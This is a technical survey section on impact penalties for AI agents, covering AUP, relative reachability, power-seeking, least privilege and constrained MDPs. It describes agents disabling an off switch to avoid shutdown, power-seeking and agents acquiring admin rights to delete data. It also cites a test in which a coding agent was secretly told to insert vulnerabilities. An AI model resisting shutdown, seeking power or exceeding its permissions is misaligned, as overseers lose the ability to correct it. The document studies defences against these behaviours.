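### Why AUP penalizes gains

Relative reachability ignores improvements, while AUP uses the absolute difference and so penalizes the agent for gains as well as losses. Ignoring improvements seems sensible, since nobody minds if an agent becomes better able to do what its designers really wanted, but Turner and colleagues justify penalizing them with the example of an off switch.

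Suppose an agent predicts that someone will switch it off unless it disables the switch. If it does nothing, it will be unable to collect any reward once it is off, so all its attainable utilities will be low, whereas disabling the switch keeps them all high. This is a gain relative to the baseline of doing nothing, so a penalty on losses alone would be zero. The agent would then have every reason to disable the switch, because it can't get its task reward while off. Penalizing the absolute difference counts gains as well, which makes the penalty for escaping shutdown one of the largest the agent can receive. Designers need this protection so that they can install a corrected reward function.

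*Towards a New Impact Measure* gives a more general argument. An agent can affect the world by committing resources to one goal, which leaves less for others, or by acquiring something useful for nearly any goal, such as a powerful general method of optimization. The post uses *power* to mean a position that makes many goals easier to achieve. It proves that an agent can't change its ability to achieve its own goal without changing its ability to achieve some other goal. The proof covers all computable goals, so the guarantee doesn't hold for an AUP agent with 30 auxiliary functions, because the goal that changes might not be one of the 30.

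Krakovna and colleagues tested the off-switch argument separately, with the inaction baseline. Agents using either measure disabled the switch when only losses were penalized, but left it alone when all differences were. They warn that penalizing gains can also discourage desirable changes.

Delayed effects matter a great deal for shutdown. Suppose that the switch takes effect after two steps and that the only auxiliary function gives a reward of 1 for each step the agent stays on. If the agent does nothing for one step, it can still disable the switch on the next, so its attainable utility barely falls. Comparing single steps therefore gives a penalty of only 1 for disabling the switch right away. The full difference between staying on and being off is 1/(1 − γ), or 250 at the discount factor γ = 0.996 that Turner and colleagues used. An inaction rollout captures most of this difference,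 because the agent that left the switch alone is off by the end of the rollout.

### Five gridworlds

Turner and colleagues tested AUP in five gridworlds, each with one side effect to avoid:

- Options: the short route to the goal pushes a crate into a corner for good.
- Damage: a person paces back and forth in the agent's way, and the agent can bump into them.
- Correction: an off switch ends the episode unless the agent disables it within two steps.
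- Offset: the agent earns its reward by rescuing a vase from a belt, and should not put it back.
- Interference: a pallet is moving toward a person, and the agent should not block it.

The agent could move in four directions or do nothing, and an episode lasted at most 20 steps. It received a reward of 1 for completing the task. The experimenters subtracted 2 from its score if it caused the side effect, but the agent never observed this deduction. By default, it used 30 random auxiliary reward functions and a λ of 0.67.

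They also ran an *ablation*, changing one part of the method at a time and comparing the results. An agent passed a world if it achieved the best outcome available there.

| Agent | Options | Damage | Correction | Offset | Interference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUP | pass | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| Relative reachability | pass | pass | fail | fail | pass |
| No penalty | fail | fail | fail | pass | pass |
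| AUP without a world model | pass | pass | fail | pass | pass |
| AUP, starting-state baseline | pass | pass | fail | pass | fail |
| AUP, inaction baseline | pass | pass | pass | fail | pass |
| AUP, losses only | pass | pass | fail | pass | pass |

The agent with no penalty passed Offset and Interference because it had nothing to gain from either side effect. Those two worlds therefore test only for faults that a penalty introduces.

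Relative reachability failed Offset and Correction, but the table suggests that counting states was not the cause. Turner and colleagues tested it with the inaction baseline and a penalty on losses alone. AUP also failed Offset when it used the inaction baseline, and Correction when it penalized only losses. Turner and colleagues expect relative reachability to pass all five worlds with the stepwise baseline and the absolute difference, but they didn't test that version. The results are therefore better evidence for those two design choices than for measuring attainable utility instead of reachability.

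The full AUP agent also planned nine steps ahead with a perfect model of its world, an advantage most real agents would lack. The version without a model compared single steps and disabled the off switch unless λ was above 1. But at that setting it would never complete an ordinary task. Reaching the goal ends the episode, after which every auxiliary value is zero, so PENALTY equals SCALE and the net reward for finishing is 1 − λ, which is negative.

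The most surprising finding was that five random auxiliary functions were enough. If objectives were unrelated, designers would need an enormous number of random ones before happening on something like "don't wedge the crate in the corner". Turner and colleagues take this as support for their view that the ability to pursue one objective goes along with the ability to pursue others, although objectives can't differ much in a room with only a few dozen states.

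### SafeLife

A harder test followed in 2020, using a benchmark that Carroll Wainwright and Peter Eckersley had built from Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die depending on how many of their neighbors are alive. A small disturbance can spread through the grid in ways that are hard to predict. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019) reports that agents trained only for reward did their tasks well but tended to cause large side effects.

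Exact relative reachability was infeasible here because it compares all pairs of states, and a world with a billion states has 10¹⁸ pairs. AUP requires only one learned value function for each auxiliary reward, and Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) needed just one auxiliary reward in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*.

Their agent saw a window of 25 by 25 cells and could move, do nothing, or create or destroy a neighboring cell. Three of its four tasks rewarded it for growing gray cells in marked areas, and the fourth rewarded it for removing red cells. The worlds also contained patterns of green cells, which did not affect the reward. The experimenters measured side effects by comparing the green cells at the end of an episode with how they would have developed if the agent had never acted.

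Random numbers assigned to billions of states would be impossible to learn, so the team generated the auxiliary reward differently:

1. The agent acted at random for 100,000 steps and recorded what it saw.
2. An autoencoder, a neural network that learns to compress its input, learned to reduce each observation to a single number. That number was the auxiliary reward.
3. The agent spent a million steps learning how much of this reward it could collect from different situations.
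4. It then trained on its real task for 3.9 million steps with the AUP penalty, while λ rose gradually from 0.001 to 0.1.

The main comparison was with PPO, a standard learning algorithm, trained on the same tasks without a penalty.

| Task | AUP's side effects as a share of PPO's | AUP's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Growing gray cells | 28% | higher than PPO's |
| Growing gray cells among more green cells | 63% | lower than PPO's |
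| Growing gray cells near sources of random new cells | 39% | 111% of PPO's |
| Removing red cells | about 75% | about the same as PPO's |

The team also tried a simpler penalty for each cell that differed from its starting value. It produced fewer side effects than AUP when the agent was removing red cells and when it was growing gray cells among many green ones, though the agent earned somewhat less reward. Only the agent changed anything in those worlds, so comparing with the starting state worked well. When new cells appeared at random, the agent with this penalty wandered and usually earned no reward. AUP's advantage over simply penalizing change is therefore mostly in worlds that change on their own, as the sushi belt example suggests.

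The experimenters admitted they understood little about why a meaningless number would protect green cells. In the gridworlds, more auxiliary functions had led to fewer side effects, but in SafeLife four or eight functions did worse than one. They suspected that AUP earned higher reward on some tasks because the penalty accidentally guided the agent's learning. When they replaced the autoencoder with a random formula, the penalty still cut side effects by 48% in the world with random new cells but made little difference elsewhere.

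The main results come from testing the agents in the same worlds they had trained in, eight per task. In further runs on the first task, the team varied the number of training worlds, up to a new one for every episode. Side effects tended to increase with the number of worlds, but even the worst AUP setting caused fewer than PPO. When λ was high enough, the agent stopped moving.

In his doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, Turner (2022) summarizes the study as showing that AUP scales to complex environments without sacrificing performance on the intended task. The lower reward among the denser green cells is an exception.

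### Tests since 2020

Later researchers have mostly kept parts of these methods and replaced the measures themselves. In *Safety Aware Reinforcement Learning (SARL)*, which also used SafeLife, Miret, Majumdar and Wainwright (2020) trained a separate "safe agent" to avoid side effects, then penalized the main agent when its action probabilities differed from the safe agent's. A safe agent trained on one task could restrain a main agent on another without retraining, and the results were competitive with a direct penalty. But the safe agent learned from SafeLife's built-in measure of side effects, whereas AUP is supposed to work when nobody has supplied one.

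*AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations* (2025) argues that impact measures are usable only in relatively simple environments such as gridworlds, because they require observable states and advanced agents operate in open-ended environments that nobody can observe in full. SafeLife already had far more than a few dozen states, but it is still a grid with fixed rules, and the 2020 team listed partially observable environments among the settings where AUP had not yet been tested.

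*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) extends AUP to partial observation, where the agent has only beliefs about the state of the world. It makes low impact one of five separate objectives, including task reward, that the agent ranks in strict order. The paper contributes proofs about this framework rather than a larger experiment.

The closest thing to AUP with language models is a method from Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*. They see three shortcomings in the original: designers must compute the auxiliary values, they have no principled way to set λ, and they get no guarantee about how often the agent will do harm. Their penalty has the same form as AUP's,

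Σ |qᵢ(s, a) − qᵢ(s, baseline action)|,

but each qᵢ can be any score, including a rating from a language model that acts as an overseer. The system also adjusts λ as it runs, upward after a harmful outcome and downward after a harmless one.

Overman and Bayati tested their method on MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark of text adventure games with categories for ethical violations such as deception and stealing. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played the games, and five copies of the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 each rated the possible actions on one ethical concern, such as honesty. In one game, violations fell from 21.5% to 10.9% with a target of 10%, and the average reward fell from 54 to 49. In another, violations fell from 30% to 8.2%, and the agent kept 76% of its reward. They also report that when a coding agent was secretly instructed to insert vulnerabilities, the method kept it close to the chosen target rates.

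The figures show that AUP's formula can be useful when language models supply the scores. They are much weaker evidence about attainable utility, because the overseers rated actions for ethics and nobody computed what the agent could achieve afterward. The system also had unusually good information. Another set of calls to Sonnet counted the violations in each available action, and the system used those counts to choose the baseline action and determine when to raise λ. Overman and Bayati acknowledge that in many realistic settings violation labels are rare or come from a fallible judge.

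One experiment did use real attainable utilities. In it, an agent crosses a 10-by-12 gridworld inhabited by eight species, whose animals are numerous in summer and sparse in winter. In a summer run of 70 steps, AUP with λ fixed at 0.2 did more harm than the version with an adjustable λ (88 versus 61) and stood still for longer. In winter it did less harm (19 versus 55) but visited only 19 squares, compared with 36. This is a fair illustration of how a fixed weight can be a disadvantage when conditions change. The world is larger than the gridworlds of 2019, but it is still a gridworld with one simple task.

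Researchers have mostly measured the side effects of agents that use software tools, rather than training the agents to avoid them. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) names relative reachability as a forerunner in reinforcement learning and notes that work on language-model agents has mostly considered side effects during evaluation. For example, SABench, the benchmark in *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026), replays an agent's recorded actions and checks separately whether it did the task and whether it made unauthorized changes. It judges changes by what the user authorized, a standard closer to a permission than to a baseline.

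## How close is a penalty on gained power to the rule of least privilege?

A penalty on gained power can seem like least privilege written into a reward function, because both concern what an agent is able to do. Under least privilege, an assistant that summarizes a calendar shouldn't hold permission to send mail, even if it has never misused that permission. Similarly, AUP penalizes an agent that disables the off switch for what it could do afterward, whether or not it would do any of it.

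A penalty on gained power closely matches the rule of least privilege when an agent acquires a permission it would otherwise never get. It matches poorly for permissions the agent already holds or could acquire at any time.

### Power as an average over goals

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. Money gives a person power because it helps with many goals, and a person under physical restraint has little power because most goals are out of reach. In a Markov decision process, attainable utility already measures how well an agent could achieve one goal, so they take its average over many reward functions:

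POWER(s) = ((1 − γ) / γ) · E[V_R(s) − R(s)].

Here V_R(s) is the attainable utility for the reward function R from state s, and E is the average over a chosen distribution of reward functions, which depend only on the state. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent collects that reward for being in s, whatever it does next. The factor in front turns the sum of future rewards into a per-step average, which keeps power finite as γ approaches 1.

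Suppose the reward in every state is an independent random number between 0 and 1. An agent in a shutdown state can never leave it, so it receives that state's reward forever, and its power is the average reward, 1/2. If it can instead move to either of two states and stay in the better one, its power is the average of the larger of two random numbers, which is 2/3. With n such states to choose from, its power is n/(n + 1), so nine states give 0.90. The agent will settle in only one of them, but having more states to choose from makes it more likely that at least one has a high reward.

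The result depends on the distribution of reward functions. If every function rewards only being shut down, the shutdown state has the most power. Turner, Smith and their coauthors therefore consider every way of rearranging the rewards among the states. If the options at one state include a copy of the options at another, plus more, then at least as many rearrangements give the first state more power than the second as give it less. So having more options means having more power under most distributions, but not all.

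They use the definition to argue that optimal agents tend to seek power. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) disputes that such theorems support the more alarming predictions about AI, but the definition can serve as a measure of power even if Thorstad is right.

### What AUP charges for a new permission

Restricting an agent never raises its attainable utility. By the same reasoning, a new permission never lowers it, because the permission only adds actions and the agent can still follow every policy it could follow before. Attainable utility rises for the goals that the new actions help the agent achieve.

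Let Δᵢ be the change in the ith attainable utility, Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅), and let n now be the number of auxiliary functions. If none of the changes is negative, the absolute values in AUP's formula make no difference:

PENALTY(s, a) = Σ |Δᵢ| = Σ Δᵢ = n · (rise in average attainable utility).

SCALE is n times the average attainable utility after a no-op, so the n cancels when AUP divides the penalty by SCALE. AUP therefore subtracts λ times the *percentage* rise in the agent's average attainable utility from its reward. Apart from the two adjustments in the definition, that average is the agent's power, estimated from the auxiliary functions instead of the full distribution.

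For example, suppose a permission raises the number of states an agent can move to and stay in from 9 to 19, and the rewards are random numbers as before. The agent's power rises from 0.90 to 0.95, or about 5.6%. The best state is one of the ten new ones in 10 out of 19 cases, so with 30 auxiliary functions, about 16 attainable utilities would rise and 14 would stay the same. When λ is 0.67, the penalty for this increase is equivalent to losing about 0.04 in task reward.

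The penalty for gaining options shrinks as the agent's reach grows. Going from 99 states to 199 also roughly doubles the agent's options, but it raises power only from 0.990 to 0.995, or about 0.5%. Under these random rewards, the penalty for doubling an agent's options is about a tenth as large when the agent can already do a great deal. A security engineer would have no reason to reduce the penalty this way, since the hundredth permission may be the one that lets the agent transfer money.

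When some attainable utilities rise and others fall, AUP penalizes more than the change in power. If three of them change by +4, −4 and 0, the penalty is 8, although their average hasn't changed. An agent that dismantled a printing press to build a loom might produce changes like these. A penalty on power alone would be zero for this exchange, while AUP adds the size of the loss to the size of the gain. In general, PENALTY is at least n times the size of the change in the average, and the two are equal only when no two changes have opposite signs.

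Real cases differ slightly from the derivation. Acquiring a permission takes time, so a goal that has no use for the permission may lose a step of reward. Also, the auxiliary functions in the AUP gridworlds assigned random numbers to whole states. If the state includes a record of the agent's permissions, some functions will happen to give more reward when the agent lacks a particular permission. Their attainable utilities can fall when the agent acquires that permission, unless the agent can give it back. The argument from rearranged rewards still applies, so the permission raises power for most distributions but no longer for all.

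The penalty can reflect what a new permission allows in combination with the old ones, which a reviewer checking permissions one at a time can miss. Suppose an auxiliary function gives reward when a private file reaches an outsider. If an agent that can already read the files gains permission to send mail, its attainable utility for this function rises sharply, and AUP penalizes the increase. But this works only if the auxiliary set includes a function that rewards some such outcome, and a random set might not.

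### Admin rights at two prices

The penalty for gaining a permission also depends on what would happen if the agent waited. The following example is original to this report, with numbers chosen to keep the arithmetic simple.

An agent works on a server where it could acquire administrator rights. There is one auxiliary function, which pays 0.10 per step without the rights and 0.14 per step with them, and γ is 0.99. An agent that has the rights for good can therefore collect 0.14/(1 − 0.99) = 14.00, and one that can never have them can collect 0.10/(1 − 0.99) = 10.00. Acquiring the rights takes one step, during which the auxiliary reward is still 0.10, so it is worth

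0.10 + 0.99 · 14.00 = 13.96.

AUP compares this with a no-op. If the agent can't acquire the rights after this step, the no-op is worth 0.10 + 0.99 · 10.00 = 10.00. If the agent can still acquire them on the next step, the no-op is worth 0.10 + 0.99 · 13.96 = 13.92.

| | The chance vanishes | The chance stays open |
|---|---|---|
| Acquire the rights now | 13.96 | 13.96 |
| Do nothing for one step | 10.00 | 13.92 |
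| PENALTY | 3.96 | 0.04 |
| PENALTY / SCALE | 0.396 | 0.003 |

The agent ends up with the same rights in both columns, but the penalty is a hundred times smaller in the second because of how AUP calculates the value of the no-op. The calculation has the agent pursue the auxiliary function as well as it can after one idle step, which means acquiring the rights immediately if it still can. When the chance stays open, the penalty therefore reflects only a one-step delay, in which the agent loses 0.04 of extra reward. An agent that never gets the rights forgoes 0.04 on every step, which adds up to 0.04/(1 − γ), or 4.

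The ratio between the two penalties is 1/(1 − γ), so it grows as agents look further ahead. It would be 250 at the discount factor of 0.996 used in the AUP gridworlds. With λ at 0.67, the agent in the example loses about 0.27 of task reward for taking the rights in the first case and about 0.002 in the second. In the second case, even a tiny convenience makes the rights worth taking. The agent doesn't incur the rest of the penalty later either, because the stepwise baseline includes the rights as soon as the agent has them.

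The small penalty on rights that stay available is an example of the delayed effects that Turner and colleagues discuss in *Conservative Agency*, where they suggest inaction rollouts as one solution.

Rollouts work for the off switch because someone switches the idle agent off before the rollout ends. On the server, nothing happens to the idle agent, so after nine no-ops it can still acquire the rights on the tenth step. Its attainable utility is still 13.96, compared with 14.00 for the agent that acquired them at the start. A rollout of nine hundred steps would give the same difference of 0.04. Averaging over the whole rollout, as Krakovna and colleagues do, doesn't help, because the difference is the same at every step.

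A rollout does help if the opportunity expires before the rollout ends. If the offer of admin rights lapses after five steps, a single-step comparison still gives a penalty of 0.04, but a nine-step rollout ends with the agent that accepted at 14.00 and the agent that waited at 10.00. But rollouts miss a gain that remains available however long the agent waits.

The small penalty doesn't depend on the particular numbers. Under the formal definition, an agent with admin rights has a power of 0.14 for this auxiliary function, and so does an agent one step away from them, because either agent can have the rights from the next step onward. Only the agent that can never get them has less, at 0.10. More generally, the paper on power proves that if an agent can move between two states in one step in both directions, their power differs by at most (1 − γ) times the range of the rewards. With γ at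 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, that is 0.01.

The penalty should arguably be small. If the server lets an agent make itself an administrator at any moment, the agent already has an administrator's power, and formally acquiring the rights changes little. A security engineer who found such an opening would close it rather than try to discourage the agent from using it. Requiring approval wouldn't close it if approval were nearly automatic. If each request for admin rights succeeded at the 93% approval rate mentioned earlier, and the agent could ask again after a refusal, the penalty for asking would still be about 0.04.

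But least privilege is also meant to limit the damage from accidents, where the extra step matters a great deal. If an agent with admin rights mistakes a live database for a scratch copy and tries to delete it, the deletion goes through. If the agent lacks those rights, the server refuses the deletion, and the agent has a chance to notice its mistake before it asks for more authority. Attainable utility measures what an agent could achieve if it pursued each goal without error, so it is almost the same whether the agent has the rights or is one step away from them.

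### Authority the agent already holds

AUP penalizes only change, so it doesn't penalize an agent for authority it already has. If the designers deploy an agent with admin rights, it has them whether it acts or does nothing, so the rights add nothing to the penalty. An administrator who grants new rights in the middle of a task doesn't create a penalty either, provided the grant would have happened anyway. The agent is penalized when it uses its authority to do something that changes its attainable utilities, such as deleting a database that many goals depend on. Even then, it may delete the database if the reward outweighs the penalty, whereas under least privilege it wouldn't have had the authority to do so.

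AUP also penalizes the agent for giving up authority. If the agent in the example surrenders its admin rights irrevocably, its attainable utility falls from 14.00 to about 10, so the penalty is about 4, roughly the same as for acquiring the rights when the chance was about to vanish. Least privilege requires an agent to lose the rights as soon as its task no longer needs them, so AUP penalizes the agent for complying. If the agent could get the rights back a step later, the penalty would be only about 0.04, but surrendering them would also provide little security.

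Changing which differences count doesn't remove the problem:

- **All differences (AUP):** the agent pays to acquire authority and pays to surrender it.
- **Gains only:** the agent can surrender authority for free, but it saves nothing by doing so and has no reason to bother.
- **Losses only (relative reachability in its original form):** the agent acquires authority for free and pays to surrender it, which is the reverse of what least privilege requires.

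The choice of baseline makes more difference. Suppose the penalty uses the inaction baseline and the agent takes a one-time chance to acquire admin rights. It wouldn't have them if it had never acted, so the difference of about 4 recurs at every later step until the agent gives them back. Giving them back is offsetting, which is a fault when the agent puts the rescued vase back on the belt but is what a security engineer would want here. Designers can't easily prevent the agent from putting the vase back while still encouraging it to give up admin rights, because the formula doesn't distinguish a rescued vase from an acquired permission. Even this baseline includes any authority the agent held at the start, so excess permissions granted by the designers still aren't penalized.

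### What the task needs

Least privilege depends on the task, so write access to a repository can be excessive for one task and necessary for another. AUP's penalty is the same in both cases, because nothing in PENALTY or SCALE refers to the task. The task affects the agent's choice only through the reward R, and the agent acquires a permission when the extra task reward is greater than the penalty.

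A penalty on gained power produces some of the behavior that least privilege is meant to produce. The agent will turn down a permission that adds nothing to its task reward if accepting it brings any penalty. It will also prefer a narrow permission to a broad one that serves the task equally well, as long as the broad one raises its attainable utilities more.

The two can also disagree, as the admin example shows. When the chance of getting the rights is about to vanish, the AUP penalty for taking them is about 0.27 in units of task reward. An agent offered 0.20 for a repair that requires the rights would refuse the job, although least privilege would allow it the rights for as long as the repair took. When the chance stays open, the penalty is about 0.002, so an agent that could save time worth 0.01 would take the rights even if it could do the whole job without them. AUP makes both mistakes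 because the penalty depends on whether the opportunity will last, not on whether the task requires the rights. Changing λ can't correct both at once, because it moves the two penalties in the same direction and they need to move in opposite ones.

Using R to judge what the task needs is also a problem because the penalty exists in case R is wrong. The cleaning robot that earns reward for seeing no mess would find permission to switch off its own camera extremely useful, and under AUP only the size of the penalty counts against this. An engineer applying least privilege would base the robot's permissions on what cleaning an office requires, not on the reward. The engineer may get this wrong, but an error in R won't automatically produce the same error in the permissions.

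Leaving the task out of the penalty also has an advantage, because AUP can then cover forms of power that appear on no list of permissions. Money, a full battery and a position next to an open door are all useful for many goals. In their paper on power, Turner and colleagues conjecture that far-sighted optimal agents tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents in their environment. A checker that controls access to files and services will not stop an agent from saving up its budget unless someone has written a rule about budgets. A penalty on attainable utility applies to both savings and file access if the auxiliary functions respond to them and waiting would not have brought the same gain.

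### Charging for the influence an agent has

Amodei and colleagues considered a penalty that is closer to least privilege in one important way, because it depends on how much influence an agent has rather than how much it has gained. They measured influence with *empowerment*, an information-theoretic measure defined as the largest possible mutual information between the actions an agent might take and the state that results. This is roughly how many bits of information the agent's choices could write into the world. An agent locked in a small room has low empowerment, but having a key would raise it, because the agent could get outside within a few steps and affect other things.

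Other researchers have often used empowerment as a reward, to make agents explore or pick up keys without any other incentive. Amodei and colleagues proposed penalizing it instead, so that an agent would avoid positions in which it could easily cause side effects. Their robot with a bucket of water near sensitive electronics would be penalized for being in that position, regardless of what it was going to do with the water.

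In a world without chance, an agent that can bring about n distinguishable outcomes has an empowerment of log₂ n bits. If an agent could bring about 1,024 outcomes over the next few steps without admin rights and 4,096 with them, its empowerment would be 10 bits without the rights and 12 bits with them. A penalty on the level of empowerment would apply to the extra 2 bits at every step while the agent had the rights, even if its designers gave it those rights at the start. Giving them up would reduce the penalty from then on, provided the agent couldn't immediately get them back. So this penalty, unlike AUP, gives an agent a reason to give up authority it already has.

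Amodei and colleagues warned that the idea wouldn't quite work as stated, because empowerment measures how precisely an agent can control its environment rather than how much its actions matter. A button that cuts off electricity to a million homes gives an agent only one bit of empowerment, because the agent can only press it or not. An agent has maximum empowerment if someone nearby writes down everything it does, even if the notes affect nothing else, because each sequence of actions leaves a different record. A security engineer applying least privilege would restrict access to the button and ignore the notes.

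Later work found further problems. The AUP paper objects that empowerment is too sensitive to how designers encode the agent's actions. For example, ten barely different ways of putting down a cup could add outcomes, and therefore bits, without giving the agent any ability worth worrying about. Krakovna and colleagues considered a version that compares empowerment with a baseline and penalizes only reductions, and concluded that it would miss some side effects. This could happen with any single total, because an agent that destroys one option and creates another can leave the total unchanged, just as changes of +4 and −4 leave average attainable utility unchanged.

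Penalizing the level of influence can also reward destruction. Amodei and colleagues give the example of an agent that breaks a vase so that it no longer has the option of breaking it later. AUP would normally discourage this, since breaking the vase lowers attainable utility for every goal that involves it. Least privilege avoids the problem because a permission is separate from the thing it gives access to. An administrator can revoke an agent's permission to delete a database and leave the database intact. An agent trying to reduce its own influence may be unable to give up that permission, and it could reduce its influence by destroying the database instead.

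## Is a prohibition the same as a very large penalty?

Under AUP, an agent will delete a database if the task reward is large enough to outweigh the penalty. Designers could raise the penalty weight λ until no available reward outweighs the penalty. For a single task with known rewards, this produces the same behavior as a ban. But a λ high enough for one task may be too low for a second, and may stop the agent from doing anything useful in a third.

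### Maximizing reward under a cap

The usual model for comparing the two is the *constrained Markov decision process*, whose theory Eitan Altman set out in a 1999 textbook. It adds a cost function C(s, a) and a cap b to the ordinary decision process. The cost might count deleted files, or it might be an impact measure. If J_R(π) is the expected reward of a policy π and J_C(π) is its expected cost, the agent has to find the policy that

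maximizes J_R(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ b.

The 2020 blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* gives the example of a government that wants to limit the spread of a virus while maintaining economic productivity.

For a smaller example, suppose an agent tidies a shared drive once a day by one of two methods. The careful method earns a reward of 4 and never deletes a file that anyone needs. The fast method earns 10 but deletes one needed file each time. The designers will accept an average loss of a quarter of a file per day. The best policy is to use the fast method on a quarter of the days, chosen at random, which earns an average of 0.25 · 10 + 0.75 · 4 = 5.5 per day.

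### Turning the cap into a price

The standard way to solve such a problem is to drop the cap and charge for the cost instead. The agent maximizes

J_R(π) − λ · (J_C(π) − b).

Mathematicians call λ a *Lagrange multiplier*. The term λ · b is the same for every policy, so it doesn't affect the agent's choice. That leaves reward minus λ times cost, which has the same form as an impact penalty. Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021) point out in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* that this form is useful in practice because ordinary learning algorithms can solve it.

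On the shared drive, the fast method is now worth 10 − λ and the careful method is still worth 4. The agent uses the fast method every day if λ is below 6 and the careful method every day if λ is above 6. At exactly 6 it has no preference. Whether this matches the capped problem depends on the cap:

- **A cap of 0, which is a ban:** any λ above 6 gives the right policy.
- **A cap of 1 or more, which has no effect:** any λ below 6 gives the right policy.
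- **A cap of 0.25:** no λ picks out the right policy.

So a large enough penalty can reproduce a ban. In general, λ has to exceed the highest value, over all the policies that break the ban, of

(extra reward from breaking the ban) / (expected cost of breaking it).

This number is finite if there are finitely many states and actions, but it can be very large when harm is unlikely. If the fast method deleted a needed file once in a thousand uses, its expected cost would be 0.001, and λ would have to exceed 6,000 to keep the agent from using it.

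A cap is easier to match with a penalty when it leaves some room. *Cancellation-Free Constrained SquareCB for Safe Controller Selection* (2026) proves that if rewards lie between 0 and 1 and some policy stays below the cap by a margin δ, then some optimal multiplier λ is no larger than 1/δ. The proof adds λδ to the safe policy's reward for its unused margin and shows that, at the optimal multiplier, the total can't exceed the best policy's reward. On the shared drive, the careful method leaves a margin of 0.25 and its reward is 1.5 lower than the best policy's, so λ is at most 1.5/0.25 = 6. A complete ban leaves no margin, because no policy can go below a cap of zero, so the theorem puts no limit on λ.

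The multiplier depends on the rewards and on how the environment behaves, not just on how bad the harm is. If the fast method earned 30 instead of 10, the multiplier would be 26 instead of 6, although the files would matter just as much as before. If the fast method deleted a needed file only half the time, the multiplier would rise from 6 to 12, because the agent would gain twice as much extra reward for each file lost. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues note that the right multiplier depends on the transition probabilities, which a learning agent usually doesn't know in advance. A rule in a checker that forbids deletion depends on neither the reward nor these probabilities.

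### Why the right multiplier may not be enough

In *Constrained Markov decision processes with total cost criteria*, Altman shows that under suitable conditions there is no "duality gap", meaning the penalized problem at the best multiplier has the same optimal value as the capped one. On the shared drive, both values are 5.5. The argument that designers therefore only need to find the multiplier is "seriously flawed", according to *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*. With λ at 6, using the fast method on a quarter of the days is optimal, but so is using it every day, which deletes four times as many files as the cap allows. A learning algorithm could settle on either policy.

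The difficulty arises because the capped problem may require the agent to randomize. *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021) explains that an ordinary decision process always has an optimal policy that is deterministic, but a constrained one may not. The agent usually needs to randomize only a little. *Randomized and Past-Dependent Policies for Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* proves that with K caps on average cost, an agent never needs to randomize in more than K states. *Age Minimization with Energy and Distortion Constraints* (2023) balances the freshness of data against the energy used to update it. Its solution mixes two deterministic policies that differ in at most one state and are both optimal at the same multiplier.

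Designers may not want an agent that decides at random when to do damage. According to the 2020 blog post, randomizing raises problems of accountability and explanation, for instance in a self-driving car. But the post also shows that ruling out randomization can cause a loss as large as the difference between the best policy and the worst.

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues give an example with no harm in it at all. An agent moves between two regions and a central point. From the center it must go to one of the regions, and from a region it can either stay or return to the center. It has to spend at least a third of its time in each region and as much of the rest as possible at the center. Choosing at random between the two available moves achieves this, but no fixed weights on the three places will reliably produce it. Suppose a step at the center earns 1:

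- If a step in either region earns less than 1, the agent returns to the center every second step, and the remaining half of its time is too little for both regions.
- If a step in either region earns the same amount above 1, the agent stays in one region forever.
- If one region earns more than the other, the agent ignores the other.
- If a step in any of the three places earns exactly 1, every policy ties, including one that never visits the second region.

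*Reward is enough for convex MDPs* (2021) shows that a broader class of problems, which includes constrained ones, can't be expressed with a stationary reward function. Such a function depends only on the state and action and doesn't change over time.

The alternative is to let the penalty change while the agent is running. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues raise a multiplier when the agent falls short of a requirement and lower it when the agent exceeds one. For a cap on cost, their rule is

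new λ = max(0, λ + η · (average recent cost − b)),

where η is a step size. Suppose the file agent starts with λ at 5.9 and η is 1. It uses the fast method and deletes a file, so λ rises by 0.75 to 6.65. It then uses the careful method for three days while λ falls by 0.25 a day, back to 5.9, and the cycle repeats. The agent deletes exactly one file every four days without randomizing.

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues prove that, in the long run, an agent following such a rule meets its requirements and earns close to the best possible reward. The proof assumes that some policy satisfies all the requirements by some margin. The designers can't stop the adjustment and keep the latest λ, because neither 5.9 nor 6.65 produces the right behavior by itself.

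### A cap on the average is not a ban

A cap on average harm still permits harm. If the cap is 0.25 needed files deleted per day, the agent can delete one every four days forever. It can also take a 1-in-1,000 chance each day of deleting 250 at once, since the expected loss is the same.

Designers can write stricter caps, and *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties* (2023) covers two. A *chance constraint* limits the probability that the total cost exceeds some threshold. A cap on *conditional value at risk* limits the average cost in the worst few percent of cases, so the rare loss of 250 files would count heavily. The paper's method adds the cost so far to the agent's description of the state and reduces the reward when the agent violates the constraint.

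An infinite penalty is stricter still. *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (2026) describes a 2022 method by Sootla and colleagues in which the state includes the agent's remaining safety budget. The agent receives its normal reward while the budget lasts and a reward of minus infinity once it has overspent. Any chance of overspending, however small, makes the expected reward minus infinity, so the agent has to stay within its budget with probability 1.

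An infinite penalty is as close to a prohibition as a penalty can get, but it fails when no policy is perfectly safe. If every policy has some chance of overspending, they all have a value of minus infinity, so the agent has no reason to prefer a one-in-a-million chance of overspending to a 50% chance. A finite penalty λ would still favor the smaller risk, but a large enough reward could lead the agent to take the larger one.

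A missing permission, by contrast, forbids an action whatever its likely outcome. In a constrained process, withholding permission to delete amounts to capping the number of deletions at 0. An agent that maximizes its penalized reward perfectly would behave the same way if the penalty weight λ were large enough. But an agent that learns by trial and error may have to delete some files before it learns of the penalty.

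### When λ is too low or too high

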